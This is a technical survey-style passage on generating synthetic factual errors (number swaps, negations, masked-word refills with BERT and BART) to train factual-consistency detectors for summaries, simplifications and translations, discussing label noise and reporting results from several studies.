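The program can also make mistakes when finding names. If it missed Dr Okafor's name, it would only lose a possible example. If it recognised "Okafor" but not the title, it would produce "Dr she said", and if it took "March" for a surname, it might turn "by March" into "by her". Capital letters help to identify names. The documentation for FactCC's data-generation code, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, recommends using texts with their original capitalisation because some edits rely on name recognition.

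Even when the right name replaces the right pronoun, the label can be wrong for the article as a whole. If the sentence before "She said the trial had enrolled 340 patients by March" introduces Dr Okafor, an output that replaces "She" with her name adds no information to the article. Devaraj and colleagues noticed that Newsela's editors moved information between neighbouring sentences, which preserves it in the article but looks like an insertion or deletion in a sentence pair. *Bridging Context Gaps* (2024) describes a program that deliberately replaces pronouns with names to help language models follow long texts. The program groups the expressions that refer to the same thing and substitutes the most frequent one that is not a pronoun for the others.

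A rule that treats every added name as a fault may therefore flag many acceptable pairs. Ma, Seneviratne and Daskalaki (2022), in *Improving Text Simplification with Factuality Error Detection*, used such a rule to look for bad training pairs in Wikilarge. They assumed that simplification may remove names, places, organisations and times but should not add any, so they flagged a pair if the output had one without a close match in the source. The rule flagged 93,030 pairs, or 31% of the dataset. Other researchers had earlier checked 200 pairs from a similar Wikipedia collection by hand and found mismatched content in 17%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the two approaches may differ in sensitivity. Some of the extra pairs could also be ones where the simplification correctly replaced a pronoun with a name.

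A detector that is given only one source sentence also cannot tell a correct name from a wrong one. If the source is "She said the trial had enrolled 340 patients by March", outputs that begin "Dr Okafor said" and "Dr Lindqvist said" both insert a name, but one may be a helpful clarification and the other a false attribution. The detector cannot learn the difference from the exchanged pairs, because the name in the output is always the one from the original sentence.

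More context would help. FactCC receives the whole article, so it can in principle use it to identify who "she" is. Devaraj and colleagues recommend that simplification systems either use the surrounding document or first rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense by itself. A program could rewrite the source in the same way before passing it to a sentence-level detector. If the program replaced "She" with "Dr Okafor", the correct output would match the source and the one naming Dr Lindqvist would not. But if it mistakenly used "Dr Lindqvist", the detector would reject the correct output and accept the false one.

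## Changing numbers and negating verbs

Devaraj and colleagues made substitutions with a program that edited correct sentences by changing a number, negating a verb or having BERT fill in hidden words. The first two edits follow fixed rules and need no language model. FactCC's program also makes both edits, but it chooses new numbers differently.

### Choosing the new number

For each number in a sentence, Devaraj and colleagues make a separate copy of the sentence and replace that number with a random one of the same order of magnitude, such as 7 for 3 or 74 for 99. They label every result a level 1 substitution. In the constructed sentence, 340 could become 730, 118 or any other three-digit number. Kryściński and colleagues instead take the new number from the same article. In one of their examples, a debt of $12.6 million becomes one of $3.45 million. If the constructed article about Dr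 Okafor's trial also mentioned 12 clinics and 1,150 people who volunteered, FactCC's program could write that the trial "had enrolled 12 patients" or "had enrolled 1,150 patients".

A detector can catch most of the random numbers by checking whether they appear in the source, where 730 probably doesn't. Keeping the order of magnitude removes another clue, since a detector could reject "7 million patients" as implausible without reading the source. A borrowed number such as 1,150 passes the first check because it appears in the article, so the detector has to distinguish the number of volunteers from the number of enrolled patients. Borrowed numbers are therefore better practice for intrinsic errors, while random ones resemble figures that a model has made up.

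Borrowing a number from the source only works if the source contains a second one. News articles usually do, but Devaraj and colleagues work with single sentences, and the constructed sentence contains only one number, 340. Borrowing can also produce nonsense. Kryściński and colleagues group dates with all other numeric values, and they describe no rule that would prevent the program from writing "had enrolled March patients".

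Neither method guarantees that the new sentence is false. A trial that had enrolled 340 patients by March had also enrolled them by June, so changing the month to June makes the sentence vaguer, but it still follows from the source. It would not follow if the month were changed to February. Similarly, if the source had "more than 340 patients", "more than 300" would be faithful but "more than 400" would not.

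Random replacements also tend to be far from the original number. If every other three-digit number is equally likely to replace 340, only 68 of the 899 candidates (8%) are within 10% of it, and 62% differ from it by more than half its value. A detector trained on random replacements therefore gets few examples of small errors, such as 350 for 340.

### Number errors in real texts

Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, studied wrong dates, percentages, sums of money and other quantities in summaries of BBC articles. They chose quantities partly because readers may not notice a wrong one unless it is wildly inaccurate. One article about the search for victims of a new volcanic eruption in Indonesia mentions that an eruption in 2014 killed more than a dozen people. According to the summary, the new eruption killed at least 11 people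 and injured at least 20. In another article, the government and a doctors' union agree to keep negotiating until Wednesday, but according to the summary the talks were "extended for a second day". The first error seems to mix up two events, as a borrowed number does. The second error turns a deadline into a duration, which neither number rule would do.

*Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models* (2022) offers one explanation for such errors. It examines how well summarisation models represent the quantities in their input, and finds that the leading architectures of the time did poorly compared with simpler baselines.

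Some errors keep the right number but change what it measures. One of the BBC articles reports that a tax on insurance will rise from 6% to 9.5%. In two candidate summaries, car insurance premiums rose "by 9%" and "by 9.5%", and three volunteers all judged the second more faithful. But the tax rises by only 3.5 percentage points, and it is not the same as the premium. In a subtler case from Kryściński and colleagues, the source dates the video game *Space Invaders* to the late 1970s, but a model's summary dates it to 1970. The digits match, so a detector that only checks whether the number appears in the source could miss the error.

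The volunteers also cared about how far off a number was. When an article reported that shares had fallen more than 5%, they preferred a summary with 6% to one with 7%. In 21 of the comparisons, at least two volunteers considered both summaries equally unfaithful, even though they had picked one as better. The synthetic labels don't reflect the size of an error, so a change from 340 to 341 gets the same label as one from 340 to 970.

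People make different number errors from models. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 79 concerned numbers:

| Error | Corrections | Example from Iwamoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value, same number of digits | 29 | 30 million yen instead of 35 million |
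| Wrong date | 24 | June 2020 instead of June 2021 |
| Wrong number of digits | 15 | 2 tons instead of 20,000 tons |
| Wrong unit or period | 11 | Per barrel instead of per gallon |

Replacing a number with a random one of the same order of magnitude imitates the first kind of error, which makes up 37% of the total. This method cannot produce the last two kinds, and it works badly for years, because 2020 could become 7315. Iwamoto and colleagues wrote a separate editing rule for each kind of error and kept replacement years within five years of the original.

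They also examined 375 wrong numerical answers in HaluEval, a benchmark of ChatGPT-generated text. Most had the same number of digits as the right answer, and almost none had errors of scale or unit. This supports Devaraj and colleagues' choice for a detector of machine errors. However, HaluEval's creators told ChatGPT to make mistakes, so these errors may differ from those it makes without being told to.

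### New numbers that are still correct

A faithful output can contain a number that the source does not. Simplified texts in particular often replace an exact figure with one that is easier to take in. In these constructed examples, every output is faithful:

| Source | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "340 patients" | "more than 300 patients" | Rounding |
| "12 clinics" | "a dozen clinics" | Different word |
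| "21 days" | "three weeks" | Unit conversion |
| "170 of the 340 patients" | "half of the patients" | Calculation |

A detector that rejected every number missing from the source would reject all four, along with many summaries by professional journalists. Zhao and colleagues found that 55% of the summaries in their BBC dataset contained a quantity, but fewer than 16% of the test summaries contained one that also appeared in the article. Some of the other quantities are unsupported, as facts in these summaries often are, but others may restate a figure from the article in a different form.

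Zhao and colleagues nevertheless labelled the journalists' summaries "verified" when they trained their own detector, HERMAN. They made the unverified examples by replacing quantities in the summaries with others of the same type from the article, so a date could replace only a date. HERMAN classified 80% of held-out examples correctly, although these came from the same procedure. They then used it to choose among several candidate summaries from a model. The three volunteers agreed on which summary was more faithful in 19 comparisons, and they preferred HERMAN's choice to the model's own in 12 of these. If the two were equally good, a result at least this favourable to HERMAN would occur 18% of the time. In one of the seven failures, the article gave a girl's age as three, but HERMAN chose a summary that gave it as six.

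Strong language models also have trouble separating a harmless change from a harmful one. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, took real claims that fact-checkers had rated true, along with the evidence for them, and edited the numbers. Some edits kept the claim true, such as "about 1000 dollars" for 1,025 dollars or "between 20 and 30 percent" for 25 percent. Others made it false, for instance by inserting a random number with the same number of digits. They applied each edit to the claims that allowed it, checked the results by hand and asked several models of the time for a verdict:

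| Model | True claims accepted, unedited | Accepted after rounding | Accepted as a range | False claims with a random number rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 69% | 55% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 75% | 73% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning | 83% | 61% | 44% | 97% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was better than any other model at catching randomly replaced numbers, but it rejected more than half of the true claims that contained a range. Testing it only on random replacements would have missed this weakness.

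Examples of false edits can make the problem worse. When Aarnes and Setty added some to the prompt, Qwen3-32B (again without extended reasoning) rejected more of the random numbers (91%, up from 85%) but accepted fewer of the true ranges (44%, down from 62%) and rounded figures (59%, down from 74%). Putting a few examples in a prompt is different from training, but a detector trained only on corrupted numbers could develop the same bias.

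### LIM-RA and pairs of number edits

One remedy is to create harmless number changes as well as harmful ones. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) tried this in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* after finding odd failures in AlignScore, a general-purpose detector that scores each output from 0 to 1. AlignScore is a RoBERTa model trained on 4.7 million examples from tasks such as question answering, paraphrasing and fact-checking. When a source gave the height of the Blue Ridge Mountains as about 2,000 ft, AlignScore gave an output with "2,000 ft" a score of 0.98, but removing the comma lowered the score to 0.02. It made the opposite mistake with a passage about Napoleon's wife, where changing her name from "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" lowered the score only from 0.99 to 0.97.

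Wang and colleagues built two synthetic datasets to repair these weaknesses. They started from claims that an existing dataset labelled as supported by a document, and used standard software to find the names and numerical expressions. The language model Mistral-7B then rewrote only the name or number, and the program put it back into the claim. The instructions contained examples of each edit:

| Edit | Examples in the instructions | Label |
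|---|---|---|
| Change one or two letters of a name | "Robert Urquhart" to "Robert Uruhart" | Erroneous |
| Change a number or date | "22 June 1990" to "22 July 1990"; "at least one" to "at most one" | Erroneous |
| Rephrase a number | "twenty-five" to "25"; "second" to "2nd" | Faithful |

The number dataset therefore contains new wording in both classes, so a detector cannot succeed by flagging every unfamiliar figure. It also includes errors that leave the number unchanged, such as "at most one", which reverses the limit. But the faithful edits only change how a number is written, so they do not train a detector to accept rounding or unit conversion.

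Wang and colleagues trained two detectors on DeBERTa, an encoder similar to RoBERTa. They trained LIM-A on a cleaned subset of about a tenth of AlignScore's training data, and LIM-RA on the same subset plus the synthetic examples, 490,000 examples in total. The scores below are AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random faithful example above a random erroneous one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Edited names | Edited numbers | Average of four benchmarks |
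|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 64.3% | 86.4% | 79.6% |
| LIM-A | 64.0% | 88.0% | 82.3% |
| LIM-RA | 84.8% | 91.8% | 83.1% |

Training on synthetic examples raised LIM-RA's score by almost 21 points on edited names and almost 4 on edited numbers. The same procedure produced the training and test examples, so LIM-RA had been trained on exactly this kind of edit. The synthetic examples improved general performance much less, adding only 0.8 points on the four benchmarks, which cover 33 datasets. The cleaner data and the new encoder had already added 2.7 points there.

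The name labels are also debatable. In a passage about Napoleon's marriage, most readers would take "Mari Louze" for a spelling mistake, though it could be a different person. LIM-RA lowered the score for that output to 0.44, which helps a user who wants to catch misspelt names but might seem a false alarm to someone who only wants to know whether the statement is right.

### Adding and removing "not"

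The negation rule looks for an auxiliary verb, such as "had", "was" or "may", and puts "not" after it. Devaraj and colleagues negate each auxiliary in a sentence in turn. Kryściński and colleagues pick one at random and remove the negation if it is already negative. In their example, "Snow was predicted later in the weekend for Atlanta" becomes "Snow wasn't predicted later in the weekend for Atlanta". The constructed sentence becomes "Dr Okafor said the trial had not enrolled 340 patients by March". This contradicts the source but doesn't specify whether the trial had 339 patients or none.

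Many sentences, such as "The trial enrolled 340 patients by March", have no auxiliary. They are just as easy to contradict, but the rule skips them because English needs an added "did" to negate them. Gabriel and colleagues wrote a rule that accounts for the verb's tense, so it can turn "bought" into "did not buy". Such a rule covers more sentences but can negate the wrong verb. Applied to "said" in the constructed sentence, it would produce "Dr Okafor did not say the trial had enrolled 340 patients by March", which could be true even if the trial had enrolled that many.

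Other sentences have several auxiliaries, and the rule could put "not" after any of them. "The trial may have been delayed" could become "may not have been delayed", "may have not been delayed" or "may have been not delayed". The three mean almost the same thing, and the last is so awkward that a detector could reject it without checking the source.

Even a fluent result may not contradict the original, as these constructed cases show:

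| Original | After the edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "The trial may close in March." | "The trial may not close in March." | Both leave the outcome open |
| "Patients must stop taking the drug." | "Patients must not stop taking the drug." | The instruction is reversed |
| "The trial had closed because of the cost." | "The trial had not closed because of the cost." | It may have closed for another reason |
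| "All the patients had recovered." | "All the patients had not recovered." | Either some or none recovered |
| "The trial had not only enrolled 340 patients but also opened a clinic." | "The trial had only enrolled 340 patients but also opened a clinic." | The enrolment still stands, but the sentence is garbled |

The first two sentences contain modal verbs, which express possibility, permission or duty. Negating "may" can leave the meaning nearly intact, so the label "erroneous" is doubtful. But when "may" expresses permission, as in "Patients may leave", negation turns the permission into a ban. Negating "must" forbids what the source requires, which is stronger than denying the duty. A rule that only looks for auxiliaries treats all these cases alike.

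The next two depend on scope, the part of the sentence that the negation applies to. "Not" can deny that the trial closed, or only that the cost was the reason. In the last sentence, "not only" is a fixed phrase that affirms what follows. Removing "not" therefore doesn't reverse the claim, but the rule Kryściński and colleagues describe has no exception for this phrase.

Some negations are faithful to the source, just as some new numbers are. If the source has "The trial was still open in March", an output with "The trial had not closed by March" means much the same. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers with logically equivalent negations. A reliable detector should give both versions the same score. Of the six detectors they tested,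 UniEval handled the negations badly in all three fields, and AlignScore's scores dropped sharply on the court judgments. MiniCheck's scores barely moved under most other rewrites, but it also handled negations poorly, especially in the legal texts. Mujahid and colleagues checked the rewrites automatically rather than with human readers, so some may have changed the meaning. Still, neither FactCC's program nor that of Devaraj and colleagues is designed to create faithful negations, so a detector trained on their examples could learn to treat "not" itself as a sign of error.

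### The severity of a negation

Devaraj and colleagues label every negation level 1, but their annotation scheme reserves that level for changes that keep the main idea, and many negations change it. The main idea of the constructed sentence is that the trial had reached 340 patients, and the negated version contradicts that. An annotator following the scheme would probably choose level 2, even though the edit adds only one word.

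Level 1 is right for some negations. If "The trial, which had opened in Lagos, enrolled 340 patients by March" becomes "The trial, which had not opened in Lagos, enrolled 340 patients by March", the claim about enrolment does not change. A rule that assigned level 2 when the program negates the main verb, and level 1 otherwise, would still mislabel the negation in the constructed sentence. The main verb there is "said" and the important claim is in the subordinate clause, so the rule would assign level 1 to a denial of the main idea.

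The fixed label for numbers has the same problem. If "The drug helped 9 in 10 patients" becomes "The drug helped 1 in 10 patients", the program assigns level 1 because the new number has the same order of magnitude, even though the change turns a highly effective drug into a largely ineffective one.

These labels affect what the detector learns about severe errors. The synthetic substitution set has 4,572 pairs at level 1 and 2,008 at level 2. All the level 2 pairs come from refilling hidden words, so this first round of training presents reversed statements only as mild errors. The detector has just 33 annotated level 2 substitutions to correct this, which may have contributed to its very low F1 for that level. FactCC avoids the problem because it only decides whether a sentence is faithful.

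### Negation errors in real texts

Plain negations seem to be less common in real summaries than wrong names, numbers and pronouns, according to a study of model output by Kryściński and colleagues, who give no percentages. Gabriel and colleagues count negated verbs among the common error types, which together made up 96% of the errors in their sample of model summaries. None of the eleven categories that Iwamoto and colleagues used for newspaper corrections is for a missing or added "not".

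Real errors often reverse a statement without using "not". In 14 of the newspaper corrections, the writer had used a word with the opposite meaning, such as "employment" where "unemployment" was correct. Gabriel and colleagues produced such errors automatically by replacing adjectives with antonyms from a dictionary database, so that a warning about "powerful" drugs became one about "weak" drugs. Iwamoto and colleagues instead started with the five words used in the contexts most similar to the original word's, since opposites such as "rise" and "fall" tend to appear in the same places. They also asked a language model for antonyms and kept only the words on both lists. Finally, they used a language model to remove any replacements that were actually synonyms.

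For summaries of conversations, *CONFIT* (2021) has one category for missing or incorrect negations, such as "Justin does not like books" for "Justin likes books", and another for errors with words like "may", "should" and "could". *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) defines negation errors more broadly, as wrong conclusions about events that the speakers contradict or never confirm. If one speaker says "We might have 340 patients by March" and another doubts it, a summary that reports 340 patients by March would contain such an error, although nobody has added or removed a "not". Similarly, one of the corrected newspaper articles stated that officials had proposed a budget when they were only expected to propose one.

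The most serious example from Devaraj and colleagues comes from a model that simplifies medical reviews. The source reports "no difference in operating time or perioperative complication rates" (complications around the time of surgery), but the model wrote that there was not enough evidence to determine whether there was an important difference. This changes a finding that two treatments performed equally well into a statement that nobody knows whether they did. Devaraj and colleagues call the error a level 2 insertion in one part of their paper and a substitution in another, so its category is uncertain. The negation rule could not have produced this error, because it would change "There was no difference" to "There was not no difference".

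## Refilling masked words with a language model

A masked language model such as BERT can propose a replacement for almost any word in a sentence, because it was pretrained to predict hidden words. It can therefore produce errors that changing numbers and negating verbs cannot, such as turning "enrolled" into "cured", and it also works on sentences without a number or an auxiliary verb. Researchers hide some words of a correct sentence, have the model fill the gaps and label the result as an error. The model predicts from the surrounding words alone, so its replacements tend to fit the context but may not match the source.

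### Choosing replacements by rank

Devaraj and colleagues used BERT for their third kind of substitution. For a level 1 example, their program hides two random tokens (words or word pieces) and fills each gap with BERT's third most probable prediction. For a level 2 example, it hides every fifth token and uses the fifth most probable prediction. The original sentence is the source, and the refilled sentence is the output.

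The table gives an invented ranking for four words of a made-up sentence, "Dr Okafor said the trial had enrolled 340 patients by March." For simplicity, each word counts as one token, and the ranking for one gap does not depend on the other gaps.

| Rank | Gap left by "trial" | Gap left by "enrolled" | Gap left by "patients" | Gap left by "by" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hospital | treated | people | in |
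| 2 | trial | enrolled | volunteers | by |
| 3 | study | recruited | patients | since |
| 4 | clinic | tested | women | last |
| 5 | project | lost | children | before |

If the program masks "trial" and "enrolled", the level 1 rule produces "Dr Okafor said the study had recruited 340 patients by March." The program labels this sentence a level 1 substitution, even though it is a faithful paraphrase of the kind a simplification model should write.

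If the program hides "enrolled" and "patients" instead, the third prediction for the second gap is "patients", so only "enrolled" changes. When both gaps are filled with the original words, the output is identical to the source but is still labeled as an error. Pretraining raises the probability of the original word, so skipping the top two predictions makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Devaraj and colleagues don't describe any step that removes the original word from the ranking or checks whether the meaning has changed.

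The level 2 rule hides the fifth and tenth words, "trial" and "by", and produces "Dr Okafor said the project had enrolled 340 patients before March." This sentence is labelled as losing the main idea, although it differs only slightly from the original.

The difference between the two levels also depends on sentence length. In the constructed sentence, both rules hide two words, so only the rank differs. In a sentence of 40 tokens, the level 1 rule still hides two words, but the level 2 rule hides eight. A detector could tell the levels apart in long sentences by counting the changed words, without checking whether the main idea survives.

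### Why no rank suits every word

The language model's highest-ranked predictions for a masked word usually read well, but they are often synonyms of the original. Lower-ranked predictions are more likely to change the meaning, but they can be so odd that a detector could reject the sentence without using the source.

The effect of a given rank also depends on which word is masked. Almost any number can replace "340", so even BERT's first prediction would probably be convincing but false. Only a few words can replace "by", so the fifth prediction may already be ungrammatical.

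Other researchers have used refilling for the opposite purpose, to create extra training sentences that keep their original labels. Kobayashi (2018), in *Contextual Augmentation*, replaced words this way in sentences labelled as positive or negative. In one sentence, the model's seventh most probable replacement for "the" was "no", which gives "no actors are fantastic". *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation* (2018) explains that a masked language model predicts from the context alone, so the new word may contradict the sentence's label. It therefore also gives the model the label.

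In that work, the label noise comes from refills that change the meaning, whereas in training data for factuality classifiers it comes from refills that preserve it. A refill can't be relied on to do either. *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) also tried refilling as a way to paraphrase correct summaries, but found that back-translation preserved the meaning better.

*ELECTRA* (2020) uses refills to pretrain an encoder and avoids the problem by giving it a simpler task. A small masked language model refills some words, and the encoder learns to predict which words differ from the original text. If the small model restores the original word, that word is labeled "real" rather than "fake". If it replaces "trial" with "study", "study" is correctly labeled "fake", because the task is only to spot changed words. A factuality classifier has to detect changes in meaning, so its labels cannot come from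 comparing words alone.

### HADES and the share of harmless refills

One solution is to have people label the refilled text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation* for HADES, a dataset based on the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. They used BERT to refill words from the third sentence onwards, with several precautions that Devaraj and colleagues do not describe. They removed the original word from BERT's predictions, skipped punctuation and very common words such as "the", and masked names whole, so that "San Diego" could not lose only one of its words. They sampled each replacement from the ten most probable words instead of using a fixed rank, and in a small comparison this gave a good balance between variety and coherence. They made 20 versions of each text and kept the one the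 language model GPT-2 rated most fluent.

The annotators saw the original and the refilled text, with the new words highlighted, and decided whether the two were consistent. In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues had asked people to mark errors in text written by GPT-3, but the annotators struggled to agree without an original to compare it with. Annotators who could compare the refilled text with the original reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. Agreement was far lower on Devaraj and colleagues' substitutions, but those annotators also had to find the changes and rate their severity.

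In the early rounds, annotators judged about 90% of the refills to be errors. The share in the finished dataset is 54.5%, because Liu and colleagues wanted roughly equal classes and used a detector to select which examples to annotate. They also discarded close paraphrases and many obvious errors, such as one date replaced by another. The early figure is therefore the better guide to what refilling produces, and it suggests that around one refill in ten is harmless even with these precautions. The harmless share is probably higher for Devaraj and colleagues' program, which can return the original word or replace "the" with "this".

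The label for a whole sentence is more reliable than these figures suggest, because it is wrong only if every refill is harmless. Suppose half of all refills were harmless, independently of one another. Two refills would both be harmless 25% of the time, but eight would all be harmless only 0.4% of the time. Most of the completely harmless examples would therefore be at level 1. Level 2 examples made from long sentences would nearly always contain a real change, though not necessarily one that loses the main idea.

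In the finished dataset, annotators accepted about two thirds of the refilled verbs as harmless but rejected more than 90% of the refilled names and other entities. Liu and colleagues suggest that verbs such as "make" and "create" are often interchangeable. In a passage on a German wartime plan, for example, annotators accepted "employed by" in place of "working in", but not "to directly attack" in place of "disarm". Masking only names would produce cleaner labels, but the detector would not be trained on wrong verbs.

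HADES also complicates the trade-off between ranks. Its erroneous refills had higher probabilities on average than its harmless ones, the opposite of what we would expect if less probable words were more likely to be errors. However, the probabilities varied so widely within each group that the averages mean little. Entropy, which measures how evenly BERT spreads its probability over the candidate words, averaged 2.58 for errors and 1.78 for harmless refills. This fits the example of "340", since the model is likely to pick a wrong word where many are plausible.

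Liu and colleagues then trained detectors on the human labels without giving them the original text. The best detector reached 73% accuracy, compared with about 55% for always answering "error" on data with this balance. Refilled text therefore contains many clues that it is false. In one example, a cyclist who raced from 1985 to 1987 was "born" in 1992, where the original had "died". A factuality classifier could rely on these clues and learn less about checking text against its source.

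### Rewriting whole sentences with BART

BERT fills each gap with exactly one token. BART, a model pretrained to restore damaged text, writes out the whole sentence again and can put several words in a gap or none. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, used it to train detectors that label each word of a translation or summary. Their program starts with a correct translation or a human-written summary and takes three steps:

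1. It hides some of the words, replaces others with random ones and inserts a few extra gaps.
2. BART rewrites the damaged sentence without access to the source.
3. The program compares the new sentence with the original and labels each word of the new one as faithful or hallucinated.

The amount of damage varies from sentence to sentence. For translations, the program draws the masking rate uniformly from 0 to 60% and the replacement rate uniformly from 0 to 30%. For summaries, the upper limits are 40% and 20%. The rate for inserting extra gaps is 20% in both cases.

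The labels come from the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the new sentence back into the original. Any word that has to be deleted or substituted counts as hallucinated. Here is a constructed example:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | "Dr Okafor said the trial had enrolled 340 patients by March." |
| After damage | "Dr Okafor said the ___ had ___ 340 patients by March." |
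| After rewriting | "Dr Okafor said the hospital had treated more than 340 patients by March." |
| Words labelled hallucinated | "hospital", "treated", "more", "than" |

The edit distance is four, from two substitutions and two deletions. If BART had restored "trial", the program would have labelled it faithful, so returning the original word does no harm here. But the program would have labelled "study" hallucinated, because edit distance does not measure meaning.

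The method also misses errors caused by an omitted word. If the source has "this is not a book" and the output has "this is a book", then "this is" is hallucinated under Zhou and colleagues' definition. Restoring the original only requires inserting "not", so the program would label every word of the output faithful. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are wrong but found them good enough for training.

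### Keeping the detector from copying the answer

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for summaries and XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, for translations. The training input contained the source, the correct sentence (the reference) and the rewritten sentence. Including the reference is risky because the detector could ignore the source and find the changed words by comparing the two sentences, which it cannot do in real use, where there is no reference.

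To prevent this, they removed random words from the reference during training, at a rate of 50% for summaries and 30% for translations. For translations, they also had BART rewrite a machine translation of the source while keeping the human translation as the reference. The labels then mark differences from the machine translation, which is not in the input, so the detector can't find them just by comparing the rewritten sentence with the reference. The detector was also trained to predict hidden words from the source and the undamaged reference. The training loss was L = L_pred + αL_mlm, where L_pred is the loss on the word labels, L_mlm is the loss on hidden words, and α is 0.6 for translations and 0.5 for summaries.

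Removing words from the reference was crucial for summaries, but leaving the reference out entirely made the detector perform poorly. For translations, the removal rate made little difference, probably because the machine translations used as starting text already prevented copying. Using them raised the F1 for hallucinated words on one system's output from 63.70 to 65.75, but starting from machine-written summaries lowered F1 from 61.70 to 38.16. Zhou and colleagues point out that summarisation models often hallucinate, so the supposedly correct starting text contained errors.

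### Results on natural errors

For the main test, Zhou and colleagues used real system outputs in which people had marked the hallucinated words. The summaries came from four systems and covered the 500 BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. The translations came from two Chinese-English systems and covered 250 sentences about patents and COVID-19. The detector received no reference. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published shares and scores.

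| System | Share of words hallucinated | Detector's F1 | F1 from flagging every word | Detector's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen (summaries) | 46% | 63.66 | 63.1 | about 63% |
| TConvS2S (summaries) | 53% | 65.94 | 69.2 | about 62% |
| TranS2S (summaries) | 47% | 61.70 | 63.7 | about 61% |
| BERTS2S (summaries) | 38% | 55.45 | 54.6 | about 62% |
| TranS2S (translations) | 18% | 65.75 | 30.7 | about 80% |
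| MBART (translations) | 11% | 41.92 | 20.0 | about 66% |

On summaries, the detector's F1 scores are about the same as those of a program that flags every word. Roughly half of the words in these summaries are hallucinated, so flagging every word gives perfect recall and a precision of about 50%. The detector's balanced accuracy is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Its results on translations are more impressive, because hallucinated words are rarer there and its F1 is more than twice that of flagging every word. It still finds only about 36% of the hallucinated words in MBART's translations.

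On summaries, a simple dictionary check also scored only two to four F1 points below the detector on each system. It flags a word if neither the word nor a synonym appears in the article. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their detector did worse than it could have because its 512-token limit cut an average of 158 word pieces from each article. The dictionary check doesn't work across languages, and the best simple method for translations, which looks for matching words in the source, scored only 29.47 and 9.93.

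The detector may be more useful for comparing systems than for checking individual words. Across the six sets of outputs, the share of words it flagged had a correlation of 0.986 with the share that people marked. However, it overestimated the share of marked words for every summarisation system, by 5 to 11 percentage points.

More recent work on word-level detection has moved away from planted errors. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, had four language models mark the mistakes in another model's answers to mathematics problems, then combined their judgements into a label for each token. Training on these labels raised a small detector's F1 on incorrect answers to one benchmark from 9.86 to 63.64. The reference labels for this test came from stronger models. The detector is trained to find faulty reasoning rather than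 disagreement with a source, but the same labelling method could be applied to summaries.

### Refilling names and relations

Cao and Wang also used BART to create errors, but they trained summarisation models to avoid the errors rather than detectors to find them. One of their methods hides a name or other entity in a human-written summary. BART fills the gap three times, and they keep only versions with an entity that appears in neither the article nor the original summary. In their example, BART changes the place where an owl was found from Flintshire to "a field in South Yorkshire". Another method hides two grammatically related parts of the sentence, and BART changes "found emaciated in Flintshire" to "found dead in London". They keep these versions only if they contain a new relation between words, after allowing for synonyms.

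These filters discard restored words and many harmless paraphrases, but they don't stop BART from straying from the article's topic. Cao and Wang warn that such errors may be too easy to recognise. *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking* gives an example in which BART refills a summary about the football coach Guus Hiddink without seeing the article, and describes him as one of the world's most respected politicians and the President of Russia.

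That paper also measures how well detectors trained on different kinds of errors find natural ones. The scores are average balanced accuracies on four test sets of CNN/DailyMail summaries and three of BBC summaries:

| Training errors | CNN/DailyMail | BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Refills without the article | 62.8% | 54.5% |
| Refills with a partly masked article | 73.9% | 60.9% |
| FactCC's edits | 68.2% | 61.2% |

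Giving BART part of the article made its errors much more useful, but some of the gain may have come from extra training, since the researchers trained BART further only for this version of the task. FactCC's data, whose errors are made by simple rules, gave better results than refills made without the article, so a language model's fluency doesn't by itself make its errors better training material.

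### The natural errors that refills resemble

Refills imitate two kinds of natural error. The first is a plausible detail that the source does not support. A summarisation model may add a place or a job title because such details often appear in similar texts, and a masked language model fills gaps in much the same way. Cao and Wang found at least one extrinsic error in 58.7% of summaries from a BART-based model. Zhou and colleagues found that nouns made up the largest share of hallucinated words in both summaries and translations. In summaries, a number was more likely to be hallucinated than any other type of word.

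The second kind is a wrong word choice. One system translated "flow channel" in a patent as "flow of people". A simplification quoted by Devaraj and colleagues changed officials who "started marrying people in the morning" to officials who "started trying in morning". Refilling can produce both errors, and researchers have also used it to add wrong details to image descriptions.

Errors that rearrange a sentence are harder to imitate. In another of Devaraj and colleagues' source sentences, the village of Glinde received its town charter on its 750th anniversary. In the simplified version, the anniversary itself "was renamed". The simplification model merged two parts of the sentence and gave the verb the wrong subject. BERT can only replace individual words within the existing structure. BART and large language models told to write errors have more freedom, but BART still starts from a sentence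 that usually has most of its words in place.

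## Training on synthetic errors first and annotated errors second

Devaraj and colleagues had thousands of synthetic errors with unreliable labels and far fewer annotated ones. They first trained RoBERTa on the synthetic errors, a step known as synthetic pretraining, and then fine-tuned it on annotated pairs. The synthetic errors are meant to teach the model roughly what to compare, and the annotated pairs are meant to correct what it has learned wrongly.

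### The training schedule

The synthetic sets contain the following pairs:

| Synthetic set | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 823 | 1,167 | 1,167 | 3,157 |
| Substitution | 810 | 4,572 | 2,008 | 7,390 |

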